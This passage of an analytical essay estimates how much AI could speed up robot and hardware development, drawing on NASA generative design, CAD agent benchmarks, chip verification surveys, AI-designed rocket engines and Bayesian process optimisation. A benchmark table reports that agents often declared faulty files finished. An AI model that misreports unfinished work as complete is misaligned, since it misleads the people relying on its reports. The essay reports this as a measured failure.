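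The gain is much smaller when the time to make the part is included. In slides for an AI summit, NASA (2023) said its usual process takes months to years and the new one takes hours to days. It also reported that one demonstration went from requirements to finished parts in under two weeks. DEVELOP3D's *Text to spaceship* gives a more recent figure of under 48 hours for machined metal parts. *How NASA uses generative design to triple component strength*, in the engineering magazine create, reports a more than tenfold reduction in development time and cost.

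These figures come from NASA, largely from McClelland, who developed the process, and not from an independent trial comparing teams with and without the software. Autodesk, which sells the software, also promotes the work, and its claim of dozens of designs in "mere hours" is advertising. Still, a tenfold gain is plausible for these parts. It would mean that a part that now takes two weeks used to take about five months, when each design had to pass between a designer, an analyst and a machinist.

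A bracket is an unusually favourable case, though. Its requirements can fit into a short list of loads, bolt positions and clearances, and NASA needs only one or a few copies, so it doesn't need production moulds. Generative design could have prevented the forearm failures in Figure's robot only if an engineer had known to include heat among the requirements.

People still have work to do after the software finishes. McClelland told Popular Science that the algorithm sometimes makes structures too thin and needs "a human eye". According to his 2022 paper, 3D printing in metal often takes several attempts because prints fail unexpectedly. NASA's slides list inspection, qualification (testing whether a part is fit for flight) and the flight itself in both processes, so the tenfold figure leaves them out.

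The software saves time, and NASA reports that it also produces parts two to four times lighter than the ones they replace. A lighter arm would let a robot use smaller motors, so some of the benefit of AI design may be better robots rather than faster development.

### Language-model agents

Surrogates and generative design each handle one task that a specialist has set up. A general-purpose language model could in principle do the specialist's job too, using the same software as an engineer. Two benchmarks from 2026 tested this by checking the files that AI agents produced.

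*EngiWorld* (Gao, Qu and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 1,301 tasks from mechanical design, simulation, machining, electronics, construction and 3D graphics. An agent might have to build a part from a drawing, or make one lighter while keeping it strong enough. *CADWorld* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on mechanical work in FreeCAD, a free computer-aided design (CAD) program. Its agents see only screenshots and work by mouse and keyboard.

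| | EngiWorld | CADWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,301, of which 306 used to compare models | 200 |
| Programs | 26 | 1 |
| Strongest models tested | Included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Best score | 44.7 out of 100 | 17.5% of tasks |
| Human expert | Not reported | 87%, from a single pass |
| Weakest area | Work across several programs: 3.6% of runs succeeded | Machining, structural simulation and technical drawings: 0% |
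| Typical failures | Declaring a faulty file finished; running out of turns | Saving no file; wrong structure or geometry |

Robot design combines the kinds of work on which agents did worst. An engineer must move a part from the design program to the simulator and then to the software that plans the machining, and an early mistake can spoil all the later work. Dong and colleagues found that stronger agents still failed, but at later stages. Weak agents usually saved no file, while stronger agents more often saved a part with the wrong geometry or internal structure.

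Some of the low scores may reflect trouble using a mouse. In *EngiWorld*, every model did worse through a graphical interface than by typing commands. But when Dong and colleagues let agents type commands on 50 of their tasks, the best agent still passed only 16%. The most common fault was a script that produced a shape without the sketches and dimensions an engineer would need to edit it. That is a serious problem for a team of humans, but it might matter less if the same AI made all the later changes, because it could revise its own script.

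The benchmarks don't measure speed, and an agent that fails most of its tasks saves time only if someone can spot the failures quickly. The scores also go out of date within months as companies release stronger models, so they are better evidence of which tasks are hard than of how long those tasks will stay hard.

Agents do better when someone has already prepared the problem. In *AI agents can redesign engineering parts* (2026), researchers gave a language model the design of a stent, a mesh tube that holds a blood vessel open. The model could change about 1,650 dimensions but run only fifteen simulations. It improved the design's score by a third, for $19 in model fees, and the improvement held up in a separate, more detailed simulation.

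The model needed so few simulations because it gave whole groups of the stent's repeating bends, called crowns, the same shape instead of adjusting the dimensions one by one. It corrected individual crowns only at the end. To check whether the model was using the simulation results, the researchers shuffled them between crowns. The model then stopped focusing its changes on the crowns under the most strain, so it had evidently been using the results.

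The researchers also compared it with Tosca, a commercial program for optimising shapes. The language model did better when there were more dimensions to set than simulations to run, but a good conventional optimiser caught up when there were fewer dimensions than simulations. Needing fewer simulations is valuable when each one is slow. But people first had to build a CAD model with adjustable dimensions, and the $19 doesn't include their time.

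*TurboAgent* (2026), a paper on turbine and compressor design, cites earlier studies with similar successes. In one, a language model's aircraft concepts were about as good as those of human engineers. In another, a model with extra training beat human experts at rocket design tasks.

### Trials with working engineers

The most direct evidence would be a trial that randomly assigned engineers to work with or without AI and timed them until they had a part that passed its tests. No such trial of working mechanical engineers appears to have been published.

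The closest studies don't measure how much faster AI makes engineering design. *Exploring the Potential of Metacognitive Support Agents for Human-AI Co-Creation* (2025) examined how AI assistants could support the thinking of 20 designers who were new to generative design. They had mechanical engineering backgrounds, and some were students. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (2026) is a randomised trial, but its participants edited the screens of a social media app.

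This gap in the evidence makes it hard to say how much AI speeds up mechanical design, even for today's teams. An engineer who gets simulation results in seconds may finish sooner, or may take just as long but try a hundred more shapes.

### The comparison with software

Researchers know far more about software, partly because developers' online tools record each change to a program. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) covers 14 studies of programmers' productivity. Ten are randomised trials, and the studies differ widely in their settings and measures. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025) describes three trials with 4,867 software engineers, in which those with an AI assistant had 26% more code changes accepted into their teams' shared programs. But *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* cites research from 2025 that found a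 19% loss of productivity.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) is the most useful study for judging whole projects. It followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub and compared those who took up AI tools with similar developers. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of saved changes by 40%. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total gain to 140%, and adding autonomous agents brought it to 180%.

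The gain shrank at each later stage. MIT Sloan reports that the 180% rise in coding activity led to only 50% more projects and 30% more releases (versions available to users). It also reports moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use. Developers chose whether to use AI, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised trial. Counting releases also doesn't show whether they became larger or better.

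Demirer and colleagues blame human bottlenecks for the shrinking gain. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI and human effort, which means that extra AI effort is a poor replacement for missing human effort. A standard economic formula shows how strict that limit is. If *A* is AI effort, *H* is human effort, and the two have equal weight, then:

**Output = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)**

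The exponents follow from the estimate of 0.25. If human and AI effort both start at 1 and AI effort rises to 2.8, output grows by 24%. Even unlimited AI effort would raise output by only 26%, because human effort stays at 1. These figures use equal weights for illustration. With a weight of 80% on AI effort, the limit would be 71%.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports a much larger number. Anthropic gives each new model some code that trains a small AI system and asks the model to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. In May 2025, its model made the code about three times faster, and by April 2026, a newer one made it about 52 times faster. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster.

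The factor of 52 measures how fast the finished code runs, not how quickly the AI did the engineering. For a robot, the equivalent would be closer to a better design than to a shorter project. The test also has a fixed goal and gives an automatic score after every attempt, which makes it an ideal task for an AI. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September 2026, reports no sustained doubling of the pace of research that Anthropic could attribute to AI. Both results come from Anthropic, but the second is perhaps more credible because a company selling AI has little reason to understate what its product can do.

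### Would the gap remain under superhuman AI?

In software, AI has sped up individual steps much more than whole projects. One reason to expect the same of superhuman AI is that when one step gets faster, the next slow step tends to hold up the project. Programmers who write code faster still have to wait for colleagues to review it and for someone to decide what to release. Robot builders would still have to wait for prototypes, moulds and test results. The work on surrogates also supports this, since even a very fast predictor may need new data for an unfamiliar design.

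The opposing argument is that today's bottlenecks in software are mostly people thinking. Superhuman AI could by definition review the code, choose the features and write the tests. The estimate of 0.25 describes how AI and human effort combine when the AI can't do the humans' part, so it wouldn't apply to an AI that could. In the formula, *H* would grow along with *A*, and doubling both would double the output. Much of the remaining human work in the hardware examples is also mental, such as listing the requirements for a bracket or preparing the CAD model of a stent.

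There are signs that AI is taking over some of this judgement. Anthropic showed its models research sessions from just before a researcher took a wrong turn and asked for a better next step. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* reports that Claude Opus 4.5 suggested one 51% of the time in November 2025, and the later Mythos Preview 64% of the time. These figures overstate the models' judgement, because Anthropic chose moments when the human was about to make a mistake. AI systems can also handle longer tasks. According to HotHardware's *Claude Is Rapidly Building Its Own AI Successor*, Anthropic says its models could reliably complete software tasks of about four minutes in early 2024, and that Claude Opus 4.6 can reliably complete tasks of 12 hours.

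The second argument seems stronger for software, where few steps are physical. Superhuman AI could probably remove most of the present gap between the speedup of single steps and the speedup of whole software projects, until computing power or users ran short. For robots, the physical delays would remain, so the gap would widen as design got faster.

NASA's brackets may already be close to that point. If design takes two hours of a 48-hour job, instant design would shorten the job by only about 4%.

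## Can better prediction replace failed prototypes?

When making and testing a part takes up most of a project's time, as it may already for NASA's brackets, avoiding a failed prototype saves much more time than designing faster. An AI that predicted failures well could skip some rounds of prototypes, but only if the information it needs already exists.

### Why prototypes fail

This table lists the main causes, with invented examples from a robot.

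| Cause | Example | What more thought can do | What still needs measuring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics the model omits | Engineers simulate the loads on a wrist but ignore heat | Add the effect, if science already describes it | Effects that nobody has described |
| Uncertain material properties | A rubber foot slips on dust | Look up known values; choose familiar materials | New materials and unusual conditions |
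| Interactions between parts | Vibration from a motor loosens a connector | Check many more combinations | Effects between parts that no model covers |
| Manufacturing variation | Two halves of a moulded housing don't quite match | Design parts that tolerate differences | How much a particular process varies |
| Unforeseen uses | A worker drags the robot by its arm | Imagine more kinds of misuse | What people actually do |

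Thinking probably helps most with interactions between parts, because engineers often know how each part behaves but haven't had time to check every combination. It helps least with material properties and manufacturing variation. Two batches of rubber with the same label may grip differently, and an engineer can't tell by reasoning which one the supplier sent.

Some missing measurements can be made without a prototype. In an afternoon, a technician could use a scrap of rubber and a weight to measure how well rubber grips a dusty floor. Superhuman AI would presumably be better than a human team at working out which unknown properties matter, so it could replace some failed prototypes with small experiments.

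### Chips, the most heavily simulated products

Chip designers simulate more before building than almost any other engineers because mistakes are expensive. Factories print circuits using a set of patterned plates called masks. One set for an advanced 3-nanometre chip costs tens of millions of dollars, according to Siemens' *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*. If the chip has a serious fault, the team must correct the design and make the chip again, which is called a respin. Verification, the work of checking a design, takes up roughly half of project time, according to Verification Academy's *2026 Functional Verification Study*.

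First-silicon success means that the first fabricated version of a chip works and can go into production without revision. Siemens, which sells verification software, tracks it in a survey with Wilson Research Group. Siemens announced in September, in *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), that only 5% of respondents to the latest survey reported first-silicon success.

| Survey year | First-silicon success | Source of participants |
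|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 32% | Industry lists |
| 2022 | 24% | Industry lists |
| 2024 | 14.4% | A sample provider that screened for experience |
| 2026 | 5% | A sample provider that screened for experience |

The 2020 figure comes from Verification Academy's *Redefining Static and Formal Verification*. The 2022 figure comes from Siemens' *The 2022 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study*, which puts the average over the previous 20 years at about 30%. Verification Academy's *Functional Verification Study Survey Methodology Evolution* (2026) acknowledges that the change of participants in 2024 makes the fall from 24% to 14.4% hard to interpret. The latest fall, to 5%, is easier to trust because both surveys recruited people the same way. But only 320 participants in 2026 worked on this type of chip, so 5% is about 16 people.

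The causes of respins match most of the rows in the first table. In 2022, the most common was a logic or functional error, where the circuit does the wrong thing. Nearly half of the designs with fewer than a million gates (simple logic circuits) needed respins because of analog circuits, which handle continuously varying voltages. Engineers also complained of changing, incorrect and incomplete specifications. Clarke's *Survey shows continued decline in first-time-right IC design* reported that in 2024 logic errors were stable or falling, but errors related to yield, reliability, safety and security were rising. The 2026 respondents also blamed firmware, power and timing.

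Chips can fail even when every part passes its checks. Verification Academy's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) describes designs that fail when hardware and software interact under real conditions, even though every block is correct and the software runs on an emulator. Harry Foster, who runs the survey at Siemens, says the data don't establish a single cause for the decline.

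More thought would probably prevent many of these failures. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, the head of Axiomise, a verification company, said that within two or three weeks of joining a project, his staff repeatedly find errors that the designers missed because they ran out of time. A director at Cadence, which sells design software, said that firms were making four or five times as many chips without hiring enough people to match. Both companies profit from such problems, but an older survey also suggests that effort matters. Siemens' *The 2014 Wilson Research Group Functional Verification Study* found that 34% of the largest designs succeeded first time, compared with 27% of the smallest, perhaps because teams with large chips checked them more carefully.

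AI tools haven't reversed the decline. In Verification Academy's *AI in Functional Verification* (2026), 82.8% of participants said they used AI in verification beyond pilot projects, though only 9% called it broadly integrated. The tools may still have helped, because chips also became more complex. Companies can use better prediction to attempt harder designs instead of making the same design with fewer respins. Some large chipmakers plan for as many as four respins, so failing the first time isn't always a surprise. Robot makers might likewise use superhuman AI to build a more ambitious robot with just as many prototypes.

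The survey can also give a rough idea of how much better prediction would have to become. If serious faults occur independently and an average of *m* remain in each finished design, then:

**Chance of first-time success = e^(−*m*)**

A 5% success rate implies an average of about three serious faults per chip. To reach 90%, designers would have to cut that average 28-fold, to about 0.1. If each of the roughly 10,000 unique parts in Tesla's Optimus had a one in 1,000 chance of a hidden serious fault, the robot would average ten faults and almost never work first time. Making such faults ten times rarer would raise the chance of success to 37%, and a hundred times rarer to 90%. But AI could save rounds of prototyping long before it usually got the design right first time, because a team can find several faults in one prototype.

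### Hardware that algorithms designed

*Efficient automatic design of robots* (Matthews, Spielberg and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that designed a soft walking robot in under 30 seconds on a laptop. The algorithm started with a rectangular body containing 64 randomly placed holes and 64 patches of muscle. It simulated how the body moved, calculated how each hole and muscle had affected the body's speed, adjusted them all at once and repeated the process. The tenth version moved at half a body length per second on legs, although the algorithm had no instruction to include them. In 99 further runs from other random bodies, the final speed averaged 0.45 body lengths per second.

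The researchers then printed moulds and cast the robot in silicone, with hollow bladders as muscles. Curing the silicone alone took more than two and a half hours, over 300 times as long as designing the robot. They also built the random starting design for comparison, and it barely moved. The final version travelled significantly further.

This shows that the simulator correctly predicted which of two very different designs was better. It is much weaker evidence that simulation can predict a robot's exact performance, because the researchers adapted the physical test to the simulator. They coated the robot and the floor with cornstarch to match the simulated friction. The seam between the two halves of the body made the robot veer to one side, so they placed it between rails. They also stiffened the bladders to stop them expanding sideways. Engineers call the differences between simulated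 and real behavior the simulation-reality gap, and here they came from friction, manufacturing variation and simplified physics. Matthews and colleagues note that the method may not extend easily to metal parts and rotary motors, which most factory robots need.

Rocket engines are a harder test. LEAP 71, a company in Dubai, designs them with Noyron, software that uses rules about physics and manufacturing to generate an engine's shape from its required performance. Partner companies 3D-print the engines in metal. The first one produced 5 kilonewtons of thrust, enough to hold up about 500 kilograms, and worked on its first firing in June 2024. Airborne Engineering, which hosted the test at its site, confirms it in *LOX/Kerosene engine test for LEAP71*, and a journalist from TCT Magazine attended.

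An asterisk in the table marks claims by LEAP 71 or its manufacturing partner. An aerospike is an engine whose exhaust flows along a central spike instead of through a bell-shaped nozzle.

| Hardware | Design time | Build time | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft robot, 2023 | Under 30 seconds; 10 simulations | Over 2.5 hours of curing, plus mould-making | One optimised robot built | Beat a random design |
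| 5 kN kerosene engine, June 2024 | Two weeks* | Weeks, including design | Worked on first firing | 12-second burn; cooled better than expected |
| 5 kN kerosene aerospike, December 2024 | About three weeks* | Not reported | One firing | Worked, but ran hotter than intended |
| 20 kN methane engine with bell nozzle | Under three weeks from specification to firing* | Included in design time | Not reported | Reached steady operation |
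| 20 kN methane aerospike | Under three weeks from specification to firing* | Included in design time | One firing | Reached intended pressure; startup problems |
| 200 kN methane aerospike, March 2026 | Not reported | 289 hours of printing* | First print succeeded* | Firing planned for later in 2026 |

PC Gamer's *This 20,000hp AI-generated rocket engine took just two weeks to design* and New Atlas' *AI-designed, monolithic aerospike engine successfully hot-fired* give the design times for the two kerosene engines. *LEAP 71 Successfully Tests Two Fully 3D Printed Methane Rocket Engines* reports the methane results, and 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 and HBD produce 200 kN 3D printed aerospike rocket engine* (2026) gives the printing time for the largest engine. Aspire Space (2026) announced the firing of that engine, which it plans to use in a spacecraft.

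These results are impressive, especially since few teams have managed to cool an aerospike. But the engines are easier for software to get right than a robot would be, because each is printed as a single piece, while a robot has thousands of parts that can interfere with each other. People also contributed more than the word "autonomous" suggests. A University of Sheffield team gave LEAP 71 practical feedback during Noyron's development, and the university says this guidance ensured that the first engine worked first time.

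An engine isn't finished after its first successful firing. The first LEAP 71 engine burned for 12 seconds in its long test, while NASA (2026) tested an engine for its Moon rocket for 500 seconds, as long as it would fire during a launch. After its first aerospike engine ran too hot, LEAP 71 did not risk firing it again and planned to cut it in half to inspect the cooling channels.

Companies have good reason to publicise successes and keep quiet about failures, so we can't calculate a success rate from these announcements. But LEAP 71 did tell Davies, a journalist at TCT Magazine, that although Noyron could now produce "first-time-right" engines for kerosene, it was only close to doing so for methane.

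The time between rounds of testing gives a better idea of the speedup. LEAP 71 tested its first engine in June 2024. In December, six months later, it tested four engines based on what it had learned. The European Space Agency (ESA) tested Greta, an engine with about the same thrust, until November 2025 and plans to test the next version at the end of 2027, according to ESA's *Greta rocket engine completes first test campaign* (2026). LEAP 71 was therefore about four times faster. Even this comparison probably overstates the software's effect, because the next Greta will be close to a flight engine and ESA's schedule also depends on contracts and budgets.

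### Learning more from each test

A better engineer may need fewer prototypes because they learn more from each one. Matthews and colleagues needed only ten simulated robots to design their soft robot because their algorithm calculated how every part had contributed to the result. Earlier methods typically scored thousands of simulated robots and kept the best, which revealed little about why the others had failed.

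There is a limit to what anyone can learn from a test, though. Suppose a prototype fails and there are *N* equally likely explanations. A test with *k* distinguishable outcomes can at best divide that list by *k*, so:

**Minimum number of tests ≈ log *N* / log *k***

Even a perfect reasoner needs about ten pass-or-fail tests to find the right explanation among 1,000. If existing knowledge rules out all but eight, three tests are enough. If sensors let each test distinguish 32 outcomes instead of two, two tests could be enough for all 1,000. Human engineers presumably run far more tests than the minimum, so superhuman AI could run fewer than they do without going below it.

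Sensors matter because a physical test produces much less data than a simulation. The soft robot's simulator tracked every particle of the body at every moment, while a real test records only what engineers have set up sensors to measure. Boom Supersonic planned about 2,000 sensors for the prototype core of its new jet engine, according to AVweb's *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time*. AI could help place such sensors and would certainly read the results faster than people.

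It could also choose more informative tests. After its first engine succeeded, LEAP 71 tested a radically different one because it expected to learn more than it would from a similar engine, according to TCT Magazine's *LEAP 71 successfully hot fire tests additively manufactured aerospike engine*. The first engine had stayed cooler than expected, so the company updated its thermal model before designing the aerospike, which then ran too hot. The update may well have helped, but the model still wasn't accurate for such an unfamiliar shape.

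Critics reply that reasoning can't supply some of the facts a test would reveal. If every measurement ever made is consistent with a new alloy either surviving the heat of an engine or cracking, even the most intelligent engineer would have to test the alloy to find out which it does. Lin Kayser, a co-founder of LEAP 71, hopes to encode all of engineering in software, but he accepts this point and says test firings produce "crucial data that can only be obtained in the real world". The Exploration Company, a European space firm, has licensed LEAP 71's Noyron software but will verify and test every resulting design itself, according to 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 and The Exploration Company Partner to Enhance Design Rocket Engines*.

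I think the critics are right about the alloy, but engineers don't always have to resolve such questions. They can use a familiar alloy instead, or make the wall thick enough to survive whichever answer is correct. This may make the engine heavier, so the AI would be giving up performance to develop the engine faster. That trade is attractive for the first robots in an industrial boom, but much less so for designs that depend on new materials.

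### What calculation can settle in advance

People have sometimes worked out correct engineering long before anyone could test it. Besides Tsiolkovsky's calculation about rockets, Epoch AI cites Arthur C. Clarke's proposal, made about 19 years before the technology existed, to relay radio, television and telephone signals through three satellites in fixed positions above the equator.

Tsiolkovsky's central equation shows why such early predictions can succeed:

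**Speed gained = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass / final mass)**

A rocket that must gain 8 kilometres per second needs a starting mass of about 7 tons for every ton that remains at the end if its exhaust leaves at 4 kilometres per second, and almost 3,000 tons if its exhaust leaves at 1 kilometre per second. These are round numbers for illustration, but with this kind of calculation Tsiolkovsky could reject gunpowder and favour liquid fuels without building either rocket. The answer depended on few quantities, and the difference was so large that small errors didn't matter.

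Calculations like this can prevent an entire programme of failed prototypes by ruling out a hopeless approach, but they can't show whether a particular pump will leak. Epoch AI also warns that it chose these examples to illustrate its point, and that a list of all the failed predictions might look much worse. Superhuman AI would probably make such calculations more often and more accurately, so its largest savings might come from choosing the right kind of machine at the start.

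### Building prototypes in parallel

If AI can't predict the result of a test, it could prepare for every likely result. Suppose each test has *b* possible outcomes, and each outcome would lead the team to build a different next version. To replace *r* successive rounds with a single one, the team must build every version it might have reached:

**Number of prototypes = 1 + *b* + *b*² + … + *b*^(*r* − 1)**

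With two outcomes per test, 31 prototypes built in one batch can replace the five rounds of the invented project. With five outcomes, the team would need 781. Using two batches, one for rounds one to three and one for rounds four and five, reduces the total to 10 prototypes with two outcomes per test, or 37 with five. A team with plenty of robot labour could perhaps afford that for a humanoid, but few could afford it for an advanced chip, where each version may need its own set of masks.

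Parallel builds miss failures that nobody anticipated, and they also work badly when all the prototypes share a mistake. Suppose five designs for a seal each have a 30% chance of keeping water out. If their failures are independent, building all five gives an 83% chance that at least one works. But if the housing they all fit into has a 40% chance of warping and letting water past any seal, the chance of success can't exceed 60%, however many seals the team tries.

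Some faults also keep engineers from finding others. An engine has to start before anyone can learn whether it overheats, and startup problems limited LEAP 71's methane aerospike to one firing. Building ten copies wouldn't have helped if they all had the same problem. The team has to fix the first fault before it can find the second, unless it guessed the right fix in advance. Faults that appear only after months of wear cause a similar delay.

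Engineers can sometimes shorten the rounds of prototyping by adjusting one prototype instead of building another. The Exploration Company (2026) fired an engine 26 times in seven weeks and changed its approach after each test. Adjustment works for settings such as fuel flow, but fixing a badly placed cooling channel inside a solid piece of metal usually requires a new part.

Cutting five prototype rounds to two therefore seems plausible for a fairly conventional robot if AI combines better prediction, small experiments and parallel builds. The 13.2-month schedule for the invented project already assumes this reduction, along with faster design and overlapping steps. Eliminating the second round would save only two more months, and the team would have no chance to correct an unforeseen fault before starting production.

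## How much faster could AI improve a production process?

After the last prototype, engineers still have to make the production process work well. For example, a machine that moulds plastic housings for a robot's forearm has settings for temperature, injection speed, pressure and cooling time. Plastic that is too cool won't fill the mould. A housing that leaves the mould too early may warp, but longer cooling means fewer housings a day. The engineers might want 98% of housings to pass inspection and each one to take less than 30 seconds to make.

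Ten possible values for each of the four settings make 10,000 combinations, and testing one an hour would take more than a year. The engineers can't find the best value of each setting in turn, because the best cooling time depends on the temperature. Each trial also uses plastic and keeps the machine from making housings to sell, so they need to find good settings within a few dozen trials.

Chip factories have a harder version of this problem. In plasma etching, an electrically charged gas carves tiny holes and trenches into a silicon wafer. A recipe is a set of values for the gas flows, pressure, power, temperature and other settings. Testing one recipe costs more than $1,000, and engineers typically test about a hundred of the many trillions possible, according to *Human–machine collaboration for improving semiconductor process development* (Kanarik, Osowiecki and colleagues, 2023).

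### Choosing the next trial

Bayesian optimisation is a standard method for choosing trials when each one is expensive. It works in a loop:

1. Run a few trials spread across the possible settings.
2. Fit a statistical model to the results. For every untried combination, the model gives a predicted result and an uncertainty. A common type, the Gaussian process, assumes that similar settings give similar results, so its uncertainty is small near past trials and large far from them.
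3. Score the untried combinations and pick the one with the highest score.
4. Run that trial.
5. Add the result to the data and return to step 2, until the process meets its target or the money runs out.

One simple scoring rule is:

**Score = predicted result + *c* × uncertainty**

The number *c* sets how strongly the search favors uncertain settings. Suppose the model predicts a yield of 90% for setting A, with an uncertainty of 1 percentage point, and 86% for setting B, with an uncertainty of 5 points. If *c* is 2, A scores 92 and B scores 96, so the algorithm tries B. If *c* is 0.5, A scores 90.5 and B scores 88.5, so it tries A. B will probably yield less than A, but it has a better chance of a very high yield, and testing it will reduce the model's uncertainty more.

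The method saves trials by avoiding settings that the model predicts with confidence will do badly. At the start, though, the model has almost no data, so all its predictions are uncertain.

### Engineers against algorithms

Kanarik and colleagues at the equipment maker Lam Research tested how much this weakness matters. They built a game in which players had to etch a deep, narrow hole in a film of silicon dioxide. Players chose a recipe of 11 settings, and a simulator returned a picture of the hole and six measurements, such as its depth and its width at the top. Each recipe cost $1,000 in the game, plus $1,000 for each batch of recipes. Players tried to meet targets for all six measurements at the lowest cost. A random recipe had a 0.003% chance of meeting all six targets.

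Six process engineers with PhDs played, three with more than seven years of experience and three with less than one. They improved quickly at first and then struggled to meet all the targets at once. The senior engineers spent about half as much as the junior ones to make the same progress, and the best senior engineer met the target for $105,000.

Three Bayesian optimisation algorithms then made 100 attempts each, starting from 32 random recipes and no knowledge of etching. Only 13 of the 300 attempts beat the best engineer, 11 of them by the same algorithm. The researchers let one losing attempt continue, and it met the target for $739,000.

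The algorithms did much better when the best engineer played first, then handed over the results so far and a narrower range for each setting. A random recipe within those ranges had a 0.27% chance of success, 90 times higher than in the original ranges. When the engineer handed over very early, the algorithms still usually spent more than the engineer had spent alone. At the best handover point, the median cost with the best algorithm was $52,000, about half the engineer's own cost. Handing over later than that raised the cost, because the engineer was paying for trials that the algorithm would have chosen better.

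An expert knows roughly how pressure or gas flow affects the hole, so they can dismiss most recipes without testing them. Near the target, many small effects interact, and the algorithms could change all the settings together, while the engineers nearly always changed only one or two at a time. Superhuman AI would presumably have both skills, so it should at least match the best human-algorithm team without needing a handover.

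However, halving the cost can save much less time, because the engineers tested four recipes per batch on average, while the algorithms tested one. If the best engineer used batches of four, $105,000 paid for 21 batches. Suppose the engineer in the combined team spent $20,000 on four batches before handing over to the algorithm. The remaining $32,000 would pay for 16 single trials, for 20 rounds in total. If each round took a day, the team would save half the money but only one day. An algorithm can also propose several recipes at once, but then it can't use the result of one to choose the others.

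### Giving the algorithms more knowledge

Researchers have since applied these methods to other steps in chip manufacturing. *Automated Discovery of Laser Dicing Processes with Bayesian Optimization for Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Leeftink, Doll and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian optimisation for laser dicing, which cuts a wafer into separate chips. Four of the seven researchers work for ASM Pacific Technology, so industry is evidently interested. *Few-Shot Test-Time Optimization Without Retraining for Semiconductor Recipe Generation and Beyond* (2025) returns to plasma etching. It uses the same six kinds of measurement as the game, and human engineers specified the ranges for the settings.

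Others have used language models, which start with some knowledge of chemistry and manufacturing because they were trained on a great deal of text about both. *Performance of AI agents based on reasoning language models on ALD process* (2026) tests them in a simulated reactor on atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film in very thin layers. The model must choose how long to expose the surface to each of two gases. Too short an exposure leaves the layer incomplete, and too long an exposure wastes machine time. The paper also examines whether the model's choice of experiments follows from its stated reasoning.

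*VPEvolve* (2026) addresses another limit of Bayesian optimisation: it can only adjust settings that someone has listed in advance. Light blurs and distorts the patterns it prints on a wafer, so engineers write a recipe that alters the mask to compensate. When they find a spot that still prints badly, they often add a new rule for similar shapes, which no search over the original settings could have found. In *VPEvolve*, a language-model agent reads the manuals, studies the layout and edits the recipe directly. It has ten runs of a commercial correction program to test its ideas.

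Adding a new rule or production step may be more valuable than finding the best temperature, because it can remove a limit that adjusting the old settings couldn't. But a software run is much cheaper than a wafer, so ten tests in *VPEvolve* are not equivalent to ten trials on a production line.

### Self-driving laboratories

Self-driving laboratories carry out the loop on real materials. An algorithm chooses each experiment, and automated equipment performs it without human help. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking self-driving labs*, reviewed how much effort this saves. They use a measure called the acceleration factor:

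**Acceleration factor = experiments the comparison method needs / experiments the algorithm needs**

Both methods must reach the same result. The median factor across the reviewed studies was 6, with a range of 1.3 to 100. The factor tended to be higher with more settings to choose, probably because random guessing gets much worse as the number of combinations grows.

Most of the studies compared the algorithm with random experiments, which no competent engineer would run. The factor of 100, for example, comes from MacLeod and colleagues, who optimised a thin metal film in a simulation based on experimental data. Their algorithm needed 100 steps to match the result of 10,000 random samples.

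Comparisons with people show smaller gains. In a simulation by Nakayama and colleagues where only one temperature had to be set, experts needed 13 or 14 trials and the algorithm needed ten, a factor of 1.3. In a harder test by Shields and colleagues, 50 expert chemists and an algorithm tried to raise the yield of a chemical reaction. As in the etching game, experience helped most at the start. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, but by the fifteenth the algorithm was ahead on average. It found the best conditions within 50 experiments, which none of the chemists did.

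The result also depends on the target. Gongora and colleagues first tested 600 designs three times each in a search for tough 3D-printed structures. Their algorithm matched the best of those designs with 18 times fewer experiments. When they used the algorithm's own, better result as the target, the factor rose to 56. A large saving in experiments can still go with a small improvement in the product. With the same number of experiments, the algorithm's best structure was only about 1.2 times as tough as the comparison method's best.

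The acceleration factor counts experiments, not days. Calendar time also depends on how many experiments run at once and how long each round takes:

**Calendar speedup = acceleration factor × (*b*₂ / *b*₁) × (*t*₁ / *t*₂)**

Here *b* is the number of experiments per round and *t* is the time per round, with 1 for the old method and 2 for the new one. If engineers run four experiments at a time and an algorithm with an acceleration factor of 6 runs one, the algorithm's search is only 1.5 times as fast. If automation also halves the time per round, the speedup rises to 3. If the algorithm could also run four experiments at a time without needing more in total, the speedup would be 12.

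Adesiji and colleagues also note that studies often leave out the experiments needed to set up the laboratory and decide which settings to search. *Return on Experiment* (2026) adds that the number of experiments doesn't show how much useful information each one produced for the resources it used. An experiment that misses the target may still teach engineers something they can use on the next product.

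### Small improvements take a lot of data

Even perfectly chosen trials can take a long time if the improvement is small. Two batches from the same machine will differ by chance, so engineers need enough units to tell a real improvement from luck. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the yields of two settings, a rough rule for telling them apart is:

**Units needed per setting ≈ 4 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²**

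Telling a yield of 80% from one of 90% takes about 100 units at each process setting, while telling 98% from 99% takes almost 1,200. A machine that moulds a housing every 30 seconds could make enough housings for the second comparison at both settings in about 20 hours. A line that makes one robot an hour, as Figure's does, would need 14 weeks.

AI could reduce this by measuring more than whether a unit passes, such as how close each joint came to its limit. It might then notice a difference long before enough robots had failed to reveal it. It could also test each part of the robot separately, or compare settings on many lines at once.

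Some kinds of tuning can also achieve only limited gains. More than 80% of Figure's robots already pass their final tests the first time, so raising that share to 100% would increase output by at most 25%, even if the company currently threw away every robot that failed. Shortening each operation could add much more.

### Experience curves

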